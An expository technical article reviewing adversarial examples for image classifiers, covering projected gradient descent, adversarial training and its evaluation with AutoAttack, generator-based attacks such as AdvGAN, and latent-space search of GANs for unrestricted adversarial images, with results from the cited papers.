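# Training generative models to produce adversarial images, and using those images to strengthen classifiers

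## Adversarial examples, image generators and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "7". An adversarial example is an image made so that a classifier mislabels it, although people still see its true class. Most research since the early 2010s starts from an existing picture and changes it very slightly. A smaller body of work starts from an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. Researchers either steer an ordinary generator towards pictures that a classifier mislabels, or train the generator's weights to produce them. Attackers and defenders can then generate as many new images as they want. Defenders can add these images to a classifier's training data with the correct labels, in the hope that it makes fewer such mistakes.

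### Two definitions

The classifier under attack, called the target classifier, computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Its answer is wrong if it differs from the true label, which for images is the label people would give. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines $f(x)$ as the classifier's label for an image $x$, and $o(x)$ as the label from an "oracle", in practice human judgement. The oracle labels only the images in a set $\mathcal{O}$, which contains images that look realistic to people and excludes, for example, a field of static.

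Their definition of a perturbation-based adversarial example also needs a set $\mathcal{T}$ of test images, a norm (a measure of the distance between two images) and a small bound $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{A}_p=\{x\in\mathcal{O} : \exists\, x'\in\mathcal{T},\ \lVert x-x'\rVert\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\ne f(x)\}$$

In words, $x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of a test image $x'$ that the classifier gets right, people give both images the same label, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. A perturbation attack searches for images of this kind. The definition of an unrestricted adversarial example drops the test image and the distance:

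$$\mathcal{A}_u=\{x\in\mathcal{O} : o(x)\ne f(x)\}$$

Every member of $\mathcal{A}_p$ is recognisable and has $o(x)\ne f(x)$. Those are the only requirements for $\mathcal{A}_u$, so $\mathcal{A}_u$ contains all of $\mathcal{A}_p$, along with images outside it. An attacker can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but Song and colleagues point out that an attacker can also manufacture a new sign with a different font and a smaller size. Drivers would still read it, and it need not be close to any photograph in the test set. Ordinary errors also count as unrestricted adversarial examples, such as a sloppy 4 that a classifier labels as a 9, whether or not anyone intended the error. A classifier could therefore have no perturbation-based adversarial examples around its test images and still have plenty of unrestricted ones.

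The usual choice of distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $\ell_0$ is the number of pixels that differ. Under any of these norms, the bound must be small for the claim that $o(x)=o(x')$ to be credible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

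### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear model to explain why a change too small to notice can affect a classifier. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ raises the total the most by adding $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

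A 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.05 and each pixel moves by 0.1, ignoring pixels that are already fully black or white. Each pixel then contributes only 0.005 on average, but together they shift the score by 3.92. In a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, that shift takes the correct class from 88% to 13%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. If every weight had size 0.05 and each pixel moved up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the typical shift would be 0.14. In a larger image, each pixel can change less for the same effect. A colour photograph 224 pixels square holds 150,528 values, so with weights of the same size, changing each value by about 0.0005 would also shift the score by 3.92.

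Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% after they moved each pixel up or down by 0.25, whichever made an error more likely. They also noted that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made against one classifier also fools another with a different design or different training data.

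Later evidence weakens their further claim that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the direction of such an attack and found significantly more non-linearity there than along random directions. The sum above still explains well why many small changes can have a large effect, but it is a poor way to find the worst image, because in a non-linear network the best direction changes as the image changes.

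### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard perturbation attack, deals with the bending by taking many small steps and recomputing the direction at each one. It needs a loss function $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is high when a classifier with weights $\theta$ does badly on image $x$ with true label $y$. It also needs the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, so the attacker must have access to the inside of the classifier. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm the update is

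$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection back into the allowed range. The attack runs as follows.

1. Start from the source image, or from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of it.
2. Compute the gradient, which tells for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
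3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the edge of that range, and clip values below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 20 steps, each a quarter of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and keeps rising reaches 0.60 after four steps. The fifth would take it to 0.625, but the projection returns it to 0.60. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it increases the loss, by descending on the loss's negative. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$, which needs less computation but gives a weaker attack.

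PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better. Later tests of published defences showed that this was too optimistic for some classifiers.

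### Adversarial training and how to measure it

Ordinary training picks the weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, picks the weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attack, which the defender trains the model to resist through the outer minimum. In practice, the defender takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each to approximate the maximum, and then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were normal training data. Each image keeps its original label $y$, which Goodfellow and colleagues compare to having a labeller who copies the label from the nearest known image. Many versions mix clean and adversarial images, often half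 and half.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image, so each weight update took roughly eight times the usual computation. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so papers report both clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under an attack of stated type and strength. With ordinary training, the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy, and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD with $\varepsilon=8$ on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. MNIST was much easier, and their adversarially trained network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack with $\varepsilon=0.3$.

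The attack used to make the training examples heavily influences what the classifier learns. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images from the one-step method with a large $\varepsilon$, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of examples and had no robustness against PGD. Training on adversarial images from any other source, including a generator, carries the same risk.

Robust accuracy is only as trustworthy as the attack behind it, since a weak attack makes a classifier look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons for PGD to fail. One is the fixed step size. The other is the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient all but vanishes when the classifier is extremely confident, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Their remedy is AutoAttack, a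 suite of four attacks with fixed settings that the user does not tune:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the suite fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic models. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell by only three percentage points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

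AutoAttack has since become the standard test. RobustBench, which *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted robustness benchmark, uses it to rank classifiers. AutoAttack scores are still only upper bounds on robustness, because a stronger attack could find adversarial examples that all four of its attacks missed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) therefore uses a benchmark that compares each attack with the best result that all the tested attacks achieve together. A more basic limitation is that AutoAttack searches only within $\varepsilon$ of existing test images, so it measures robustness to members of $\mathcal{A}_p$, and a good score is little evidence of robustness to the rest of $\mathcal{A}_u$.

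### How image generators work

Reaching the rest of $\mathcal{A}_u$ requires a way to make recognisable images that are not copies of existing ones. Most work on adversarial images uses one of two families of generator for this.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. In the original design, from *Generative Adversarial Nets* by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, the generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$ of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between updating $D$ to increase and $G$ to decrease $\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$, where $x$ stands for real images. The generator never receives training images and learns only from the gradient that comes back through the discriminator. If it trains too far ahead of the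 discriminator, it can map many latent vectors to the same image. After training, the generator works without the discriminator and produces an image from a new latent vector in a single pass. Feeding a label to both networks makes it possible to choose the image's class. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016) introduced a variant, AC-GAN, in which the generator receives the label and the discriminator predicts both the class of each image and whether it is real. The generator then trains to make images that the discriminator classifies correctly and accepts as real. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks. An ordinary GAN produces adversarial examples only by accident, and its discriminator is not the target classifier.

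A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) take a training image $x_0$, pick a random time $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and blend in Gaussian noise $n$ to get $x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$. The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so hardly any of the image is left at $t=1{,}000$. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and is trained to predict $n$, with squared error as the loss. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards from $t=1{,}000$. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts a small part of it, rescales the result and, at every step but the final one, adds a little fresh noise. The random numbers serve as the latent vector, though the starting noise alone has as many numbers as the image has pixel values. The network can also receive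 a class label. In the model used in *Deceptive Diffusion*, by Beerens, Higham and Higham, a small trainable encoder converts the label into the same form as the time signal and adds the two together, so the network learns to remove noise in a way that suits the requested class.

Neither training objective includes a target classifier, so researchers must add one to get adversarial images from these models. Song and colleagues search for latent vectors whose images the classifier gets wrong. Others change the generator's weights or its training data.

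### Per-image attacks and adversarial generators compared

PGD needs a labelled source image and the target classifier's gradients every time it runs. A generator trained to produce adversarial images needs a latent vector and a class label, because the classifier, or a set of already attacked images, was used during training. Beerens and colleagues note that a traditional attack perturbs an existing image, while their model can create any number of new images with no direct link to a training or test image. Searching an ordinary generator for adversarial images also needs no source image, but each result requires a new search using the classifier.

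Any gain in speed from using a generator instead of PGD depends on the type of generator. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) estimates that one adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the classifier, and reports testing on a quarter of the images, with 40 attack steps instead of 100, to save computation. A trained GAN needs one forward pass. A diffusion model of the kind Ho and colleagues describe needs 1,000, which may well take more computation than running PGD. Training the generator takes further computation, which is worthwhile only if the generator then produces many images. The generator may also need retraining during adversarial training, because the classifier keeps changing. PGD always attacks the current version of the classifier, whereas a generator trained against earlier weights keeps producing adversarial examples for those weights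 until someone retrains it.

A perturbation attack keeps the change to an image within an explicit bound $\varepsilon$, which anyone can check by subtracting one image from the other. A generator is limited only by what it has learned to draw, so it can vary a digit's slant or stroke thickness, changes that would exceed any reasonable $\varepsilon$. Song and colleagues note that an ideal generator would produce exactly the set $\mathcal{O}$ of legitimate images. Real generators only approximate this set, so they can also produce a smudge.

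The true label is less certain for a generated image than for a perturbed one. A perturbed image keeps the label of its source image, on the assumption that a small change cannot alter what people see. This assumption is fairly safe at the usual bounds but weakens as the bound grows. Mądry and colleagues show MNIST digits with large $\ell_2$ perturbations that they think could confuse a human. A generated image has no source image, so its label is the class that the generator was asked to depict, on the assumption that the picture matches. Suppose the generator is asked for a 3 but draws an 8, and the classifier answers "8". The attack would count as a success although the classifier was right, and adversarial training on that image would teach the classifier to call an 8 a 3. Song and colleagues therefore had five people label each generated image. Their attack success rate, the share of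 attempts that fool the classifier, counts only the images that the majority placed in the intended class.

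## Networks trained to perturb a given image

In 2017 and 2018 several groups trained networks to replace PGD's iterative search with a single forward pass. Such a network takes an image, or in some designs only random noise, and outputs a small perturbation, which the attacker adds to the image. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) introduced one of the first designs, with one loss term for fooling the classifier and another for keeping the result close to the original image in $\ell_2$ distance. AdvGAN (2018), which later work has used as a baseline, added a discriminator.

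### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, train a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ while the target classifier $f$ stays fixed. The generator turns an image $x$ into a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same size, and the sum $x+G(x)$ goes to both $D$ and $f$. There are three loss terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f(x+G(x),\,t)$$

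$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}_x\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}_x\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\ \lVert G(x)\rVert_2-c\big)$$

The adversarial term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the classifier assigns the perturbed image to $t$, a wrong class that the attacker chose. Xiao and colleagues compute it as the highest score of any other class minus the score of $t$, and set it to zero once $t$ is ahead, so fooling the classifier by a wider margin does not reduce the loss further. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the standard GAN loss, except that the discriminator compares perturbed images with real images of the same true class. The hinge term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$ is zero while the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length is at most $c$, a limit the attacker sets, and grows with any excess. The generator minimises the full objective, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$,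 and the discriminator maximises it. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much realism and small perturbation size matter relative to fooling the classifier.

The hinge term only discourages large perturbations. To compare attacks fairly, Xiao and colleagues also held every method to an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.3 on MNIST and of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale, on CIFAR-10. Against classifiers with no defence, they reported attack success rates of 97.1% to 98.3% on three MNIST models, and on CIFAR-10 of 94.7% for a 32-layer residual network and 99.3% for a wider one. Once trained, the generator made 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately.

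The discriminator improved the attack's success rate as well as the images' appearance. On the MNIST classifier with the 98.3% success rate, dropping the discriminator lowered the rate to 91.1%. Also replacing the hinge with a plain penalty on $\ell_2$ length, which is close to Baluja and Fischer's objective, lowered it to 86.2%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that images closer to real ones fool classifiers better, though the comparison doesn't rule out other effects of the extra loss term.

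They also attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.01. All 100 attempts succeeded. Fifty crowd workers then chose the more realistic image from pairs of original and perturbed versions. They picked the perturbed one in 49.4% of 500 choices, about the rate expected from guessing. The workers did not name the class, but changes this small almost certainly did not alter it.

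### When the attacker cannot see inside the classifier

Training the generator requires gradients through the target classifier. An attacker who can only submit images and read the outputs cannot compute these gradients, so Xiao and colleagues first train a copy of the classifier by distillation. They submit images from outside the classifier's training set and train the copy to reproduce its outputs. They then train the generator against the copy.

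A copy made once, from ordinary images, worked badly. On CIFAR-10 the resulting perturbations fooled the hidden classifiers in only 10.3% and 13.3% of attempts. The copy had learned to agree with the original on ordinary images, and nothing in its training had tested whether the two agreed on perturbed ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore alternated two steps:

1. Update the generator and discriminator against the current copy.
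2. Submit the newly perturbed images to the hidden classifier, and update the copy on those answers together with the answers for the original images.

Repeatedly querying the original classifier to correct the copy raised the success rates on CIFAR-10 to 78.5% and 81.8%. On MNIST they rose from between 30.7% and 87.3% to between 90.1% and 94.0%. Xiao and colleagues say the method does not depend on transfer. That seems too strong, since perturbations made to fool the copy still have to fool the original. The queries make this much more likely, because they correct the copy on the same images that the generator is producing.

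### Variants

The AdvGAN generator receives only the image, so its target class is fixed during training. AI-GAN (2020) also gives the generator the target class, so one generator can serve every target, and it trains a separate attacker together with the generator and discriminator. *AdvGAN++* (2019) gives the generator the classifier's internal features of the image, on the grounds that these are easier to disturb than pixels, and reports higher success rates than AdvGAN.

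*NAG* (2017) trains a generator that takes random noise instead of an image as input and produces a perturbation that has to work on many different images. If the loss rewarded only fooling the classifier, the generator could produce the same few effective perturbations whatever the noise, so *NAG* adds a diversity term. During training, it adds two generated perturbations to the same image and rewards the generator for making the classifier's internal features differ widely between the two results. The fooling and diversity terms have equal weight. The trained generator represents a distribution of perturbations, from which an attacker can sample as many as needed.

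### AdvGAN against defended classifiers

Fooling an undefended classifier is easy, since PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on adversarially trained classifiers, with an attacker who did not know about the defence and trained the generator on the undefended version. Against networks trained on multi-step attacks, AdvGAN's success rate fell to between 5.6% and 12.6% on MNIST and to 20.75% and 29.47% on CIFAR-10. It still beat both the fast gradient sign method and the per-image optimisation attack in 14 of the 15 combinations of classifier and defence.

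With full access to a public MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, AdvGAN reduced the network's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% under PGD. Most of this difference probably came from running PGD with weak settings, since Mądry and colleagues had already reported 89.3% for such a network under their own strongest PGD attack.

Later results point the other way. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) trained new AdvGAN generators against PGD-trained classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy fell from 59.78% on clean images to 55.39% under AdvGAN and 22.44% under 100 steps of PGD. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the three figures were 90.74%, 88.10% and 40.37%. AdvGAN found only a small fraction of the adversarial examples that PGD found within the same perturbation range. Training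 a classifier against a generator like this means using an attack that becomes less effective as the classifier improves.

### Learned attackers inside adversarial training

Training a classifier on a generator's images can take less computation than using PGD, because a generator avoids PGD's repeated passes through the classifier. It may also provide more varied attacks. Baytaş and Deb argue that PGD keeps pushing images towards similar points on the edge of the allowed range, so the classifier overfits to one kind of attack. Baluja and Fischer had already proposed training a set of perturbation networks, each targeting different wrong classes, at intervals during the classifier's training to expose it to a changing mix of attacks.

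Replacing PGD with a network $g$ that has weights $\phi$ changes the inner maximum of adversarial training. If every output of $g_\phi$ stays within the bound $\varepsilon$, then

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+g_\phi(x),\,y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

because $g_\phi(x)$ is only one of the perturbations $\delta$ that the right-hand side considers. The defender minimises the left-hand side and hopes that the right-hand side follows. A classifier can lower the left-hand side by becoming robust, but it can also do so by ending up with weaknesses that the network is unable to find. The training loss looks equally good in both cases. PGD has the same problem in principle, but the gap is usually much smaller.

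*Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) was an early attempt to train a network to perturb a given image. The generator receives the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the pixels, and outputs a perturbation. Its loss is that probability on the perturbed image plus a penalty on the perturbation's squared $\ell_2$ length. The penalty's weight needs careful tuning, because the perturbations become huge if it is too small and vanish if it is too large. Training alternates between one generator update and one classifier update, and the classifier's loss weights clean and perturbed images equally.

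On a deliberately small network, this raised clean accuracy from 77.48% to 80.33% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.32% to 50.44% on CIFAR-100, more than dropout or training on one-step attacks did. The evidence for robustness is much weaker. Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy only under one-step attacks, and did not test PGD attacks or compare against a PGD-trained network. Croce and Hein did not include the method in their AutoAttack tests. A classifier can resist one-step attacks and still fail completely against PGD, so the plots don't show whether this one was robust.

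*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) varies what the attacking network receives. The "naive" attacker gets only the image. The gradient attacker also gets the gradient of the classifier's loss. The two-step attacker applies the same network twice, with a fresh gradient the second time. *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang and colleagues, 2019) adds random noise to the image and gradient, applies the generator repeatedly to strengthen the perturbation, and uses a diversity loss. Baytaş and Deb's generator takes no image or gradient as input and instead turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation. It learns to push the classifier's internal features for a batch of perturbed images away from those for the clean batch, while the classifier learns to bring them back together and predict the right labels.

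The table compares these defences on CIFAR-10 with the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues under the same type of attack. The bound is about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale throughout. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly minimizes the correct class's score minus the highest other score.

| Defence | Attacking network's input | Clean accuracy | Attack | Robust accuracy | PGD-trained network |
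|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, naive | image | 94.53% | PGD, 20 steps | 0.01% | 47.04% |
| Jiang and colleagues, gradient | image, gradient | 85.84% | PGD, 20 steps | 51.17% | 47.04% |
| Jiang and colleagues, two-step | image, two gradients | 85.35% | PGD, 20 steps | 54.32% | 47.04% |
| Jang and colleagues | image, gradient, noise | 78.91% | AutoAttack | 34.95% | 44.04% |
| Baytaş and Deb | noise | 94.17% | CW, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |

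The PGD-trained figures come from published results, and the networks differ in design, so gaps of a few points mean little. The naive attacker's failure is far larger, since the classifier trained against it kept almost all the clean accuracy of ordinary training but had essentially no robustness. A version with a smaller attacking network scored 28.44% against the fast gradient sign method but again only 0.01% against 20 steps of PGD, so the one-step test alone would have overstated its robustness.

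The most damaging perturbation for an image depends on the classifier's current weights, which change with every update. A network that receives only the image has to track these changes in its own weights, which probably explains why Jiang and colleagues found its training unstable. The gradient gives the network this information directly, and the attacking networks that received it came close to PGD in strength. The gradient attacker reduced the accuracy of the classifier it was trained with to 49.68%, compared with 47.72% for 100 steps of PGD. Such a network is something like a learned version of PGD's update rule. Training with it took 618 seconds per pass over the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 1,311 for PGD training with ten steps.

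The gains of the two gradient-fed attackers also held on CIFAR-100, where Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD baseline themselves. Robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 28.67% and 31.03%, against 23.75% for the baseline. These are the best results for a learned attacker here, and they may well be real, but the defences were tested only against PGD and CW. One warning sign is that the gradient-fed version of the defence with the smaller attacking network scored 53.02% under PGD but only 42.72% under CW.

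Jiang and colleagues also combined their gradient attacker with adversarial interpolation, a training method that moves an image's internal features towards those of another image and softens its label. They reported 73.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of CW. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a classifier trained with adversarial interpolation but without the learned attacker, and measured 36.45% robust accuracy, compared with the reported 68.7%. They did not test any of Jiang and colleagues' classifiers.

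Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of Jang and colleagues' defence on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from the reported 37.40% to 34.95%, so the original evaluation was sound, but the PGD-trained network is nine points better. On MNIST, accuracy fell from the reported 94.61% to 87.99%, just under the PGD-trained network's 88.50%. Almost all of that drop came from the gradient-free Square Attack, since the improved version of PGD in the same suite had left accuracy at 94.05%. An evaluation with gradient attacks alone would have wrongly put the defence well ahead of PGD training on MNIST.

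The noise-fed defence of Baytaş and Deb shows the same problem in a different form. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.24% under 10 steps of PGD to 57.50% under 20 and 48.62% under 100, while the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell only from 47.33% to 45.29%. The steep decline suggests that the shorter attacks missed existing adversarial examples, and CW found many more. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the defence stayed ahead of PGD training even under 100 steps of CW, by 15 and 5 points respectively. However, it uses the feature distance from an earlier method, feature scattering, whose reported accuracy of 60.6% on CIFAR-10 fell to 36.64% under AutoAttack. Baytaş and Deb did not run AutoAttack on their own classifiers.

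### Rob-GAN

Liu and Hsieh (2019), in *Rob-GAN*, also added a generator to adversarial training but kept PGD as the attacker. They had noticed that adversarial training makes a classifier robust around its training images but much less robust around test images, so they used the generator to supply more images. The classifier is also the GAN's discriminator. PGD perturbs the real images, and the classifier learns to label them and to tell them from generated ones. In a final stage, it trains on classification alone, with PGD applied to both real and generated images.

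On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound equal to about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale, Rob-GAN reached 57.43% robust accuracy, against 53.74% for PGD training with the same network design. At twice that bound, the figures were 30.25% and 23.58%. Clean accuracy was almost equal, so the gain was in robustness. The gain is less clear on 143 ImageNet classes. Robust accuracy rose from 12.52% to 19.1% at one of the tested bounds, but clean accuracy also rose, from 20.05% to 32.4%, and the share of correctly labelled images that stayed correctly labelled under attack fell slightly, from 62% to 59%. Liu and Hsieh tested only with PGD, and Croce and Hein's tests do not cover Rob-GAN.

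### The limits of a bounded perturbation

These defences date from 2017 to 2021. One of the later ones, *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021), trains a noise generator to make a classifier robust to several types of perturbation at once, whereas most defences handle a single norm. By 2020, the most robust classifiers in Croce and Hein's tests were variations on the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The best used extra training data and reached 59.53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A newer defence with a learned attacker would need comparable accuracy under AutoAttack before its speed became much of an advantage.

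At best, a perturbation network matches the inner maximum that PGD approximates, so training against it leaves out every unrestricted adversarial example further than $\varepsilon$ from a source image. Drawing fresh noise for the same source image gives more perturbations, but only within the same small range. Rob-GAN's generator produces whole images, but its loss rewards images that the classifier labels correctly rather than images that fool it.

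## Searching or steering a generator that was trained only on ordinary images

An ordinary generator already produces some images that a classifier gets wrong, so the simplest attack is to keep generating images and save those. This is slow against an accurate classifier. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, found that a classifier was about as accurate on a diffusion model's output as on real photographs. A classifier that gets 95% of generated images right misclassifies only one in 20, and in some of those the generator will have drawn the wrong thing.

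The target classifier's gradients can make the search for adversarial images much more efficient without changing the generator's weights. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes attacks that perturb a frozen diffusion model's latents from attacks that guide its sampling with a classifier. Latent perturbation began with GANs, before diffusion attacks existed.

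### Searching a GAN's latent space

Song and colleagues use an AC-GAN, the type of GAN whose discriminator also predicts the class of each image. The attacker chooses an intended label $y$, a wrong class $y'$ and a random latent vector $z^0$. Gradient descent then looks for a latent vector $z$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}_0+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_0=-\log p_f\big(y'\mid G(z,y)\big)$$

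$$\mathcal{L}_1=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-r,\ 0\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2=-\log p_c\big(y\mid G(z,y)\big)$$

Here $p_f$ is the probability that the target classifier gives to a class, $p_c$ is the corresponding probability from the AC-GAN's auxiliary classifier, $k$ is the length of the latent vector and $r$ is a small allowance. The attacker sets the positive weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

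$\mathcal{L}_0$ rewards fooling the target. Without it, the search would return ordinary pictures, which the target mostly gets right.

The term $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps every number in $z$ within about $r$ of its random starting value in $z^0$. Song and colleagues warn that without this term, the search might end at the same picture for a given class every time, even from a different $z^0$. The term probably also protects image quality, since the generator was trained only on latent vectors drawn from a normal distribution, and an unconstrained search could move far from such vectors.

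$\mathcal{L}_2$ keeps the auxiliary classifier's prediction at the intended label. Without it, the easiest way to make the target classifier predict 8 may be to turn the requested 3 into an 8. This safeguard depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes, which Song and colleagues only hypothesise. The search can also fool the auxiliary classifier, which is itself a neural network, so they still needed people to label the results.

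A small search region is enough for a reason similar to the one that explains perturbation attacks. If the target's score is roughly linear in $z$, small changes to all $k$ numbers in $z$ add up, just as small changes to many pixels do. Unlike a pixel perturbation, though, a small move in $z$ changes the whole picture coherently, because the image still comes from the generator.

Song and colleagues also tried adding a little pixel noise to the generator's output and optimising the noise together with $z$. Ordinary perturbation attacks are a special case of this method. If we replace the GAN with a lookup table of test images and fix the choice of image, only the noise is left to optimise, and the result is close to PGD.

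### Certified and adversarially trained classifiers

Song and colleagues first attacked two certified defences on MNIST. A certified defence comes with a proof, for particular images, that no perturbation within a stated bound can change the classifier's answer. With an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.1, perturbation attacks could provably succeed on at most 35.0% of images for a classifier by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, and on at most 5.8% for one by Kolter and Wong. The latent search had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% against these classifiers, respectively.

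Song and colleagues collected 1,000 images per digit that already fooled the classifier. The success rate is the share of those images that crowd workers placed in the intended class. The remaining 11% to 13% did not clearly show the intended digit. The rates don't measure how many searches failed to fool the classifier.

The certificates remain valid. Each one guarantees that every $x$ with $\lVert x-x'\rVert_\infty\le 0.1$ gets the same label as a known image $x'$. A newly drawn digit with a different slant differs from every known image by far more than 0.1 at many pixels, so none of these guarantees cover it. In the notation of the two definitions, the certificates limit $\mathcal{A}_p$, and the search finds members of $\mathcal{A}_u$ outside it. Ordinary new digits have no guarantee either, and the two classifiers mislabel 4.2% and 1.8% of the standard test set without any attack. Song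 and colleagues state that they have not broken the defences. Their result does show that a proof about small neighbourhoods does not necessarily extend to new images of the same classes.

They then attacked adversarially trained networks, this time requiring the network to assign each image a particular wrong class. They used MNIST, the house numbers of SVHN, and the celebrity faces of CelebA, which the classifier had to label as female or male.

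| Adversarially trained network | PGD success | Latent search | Latent search with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

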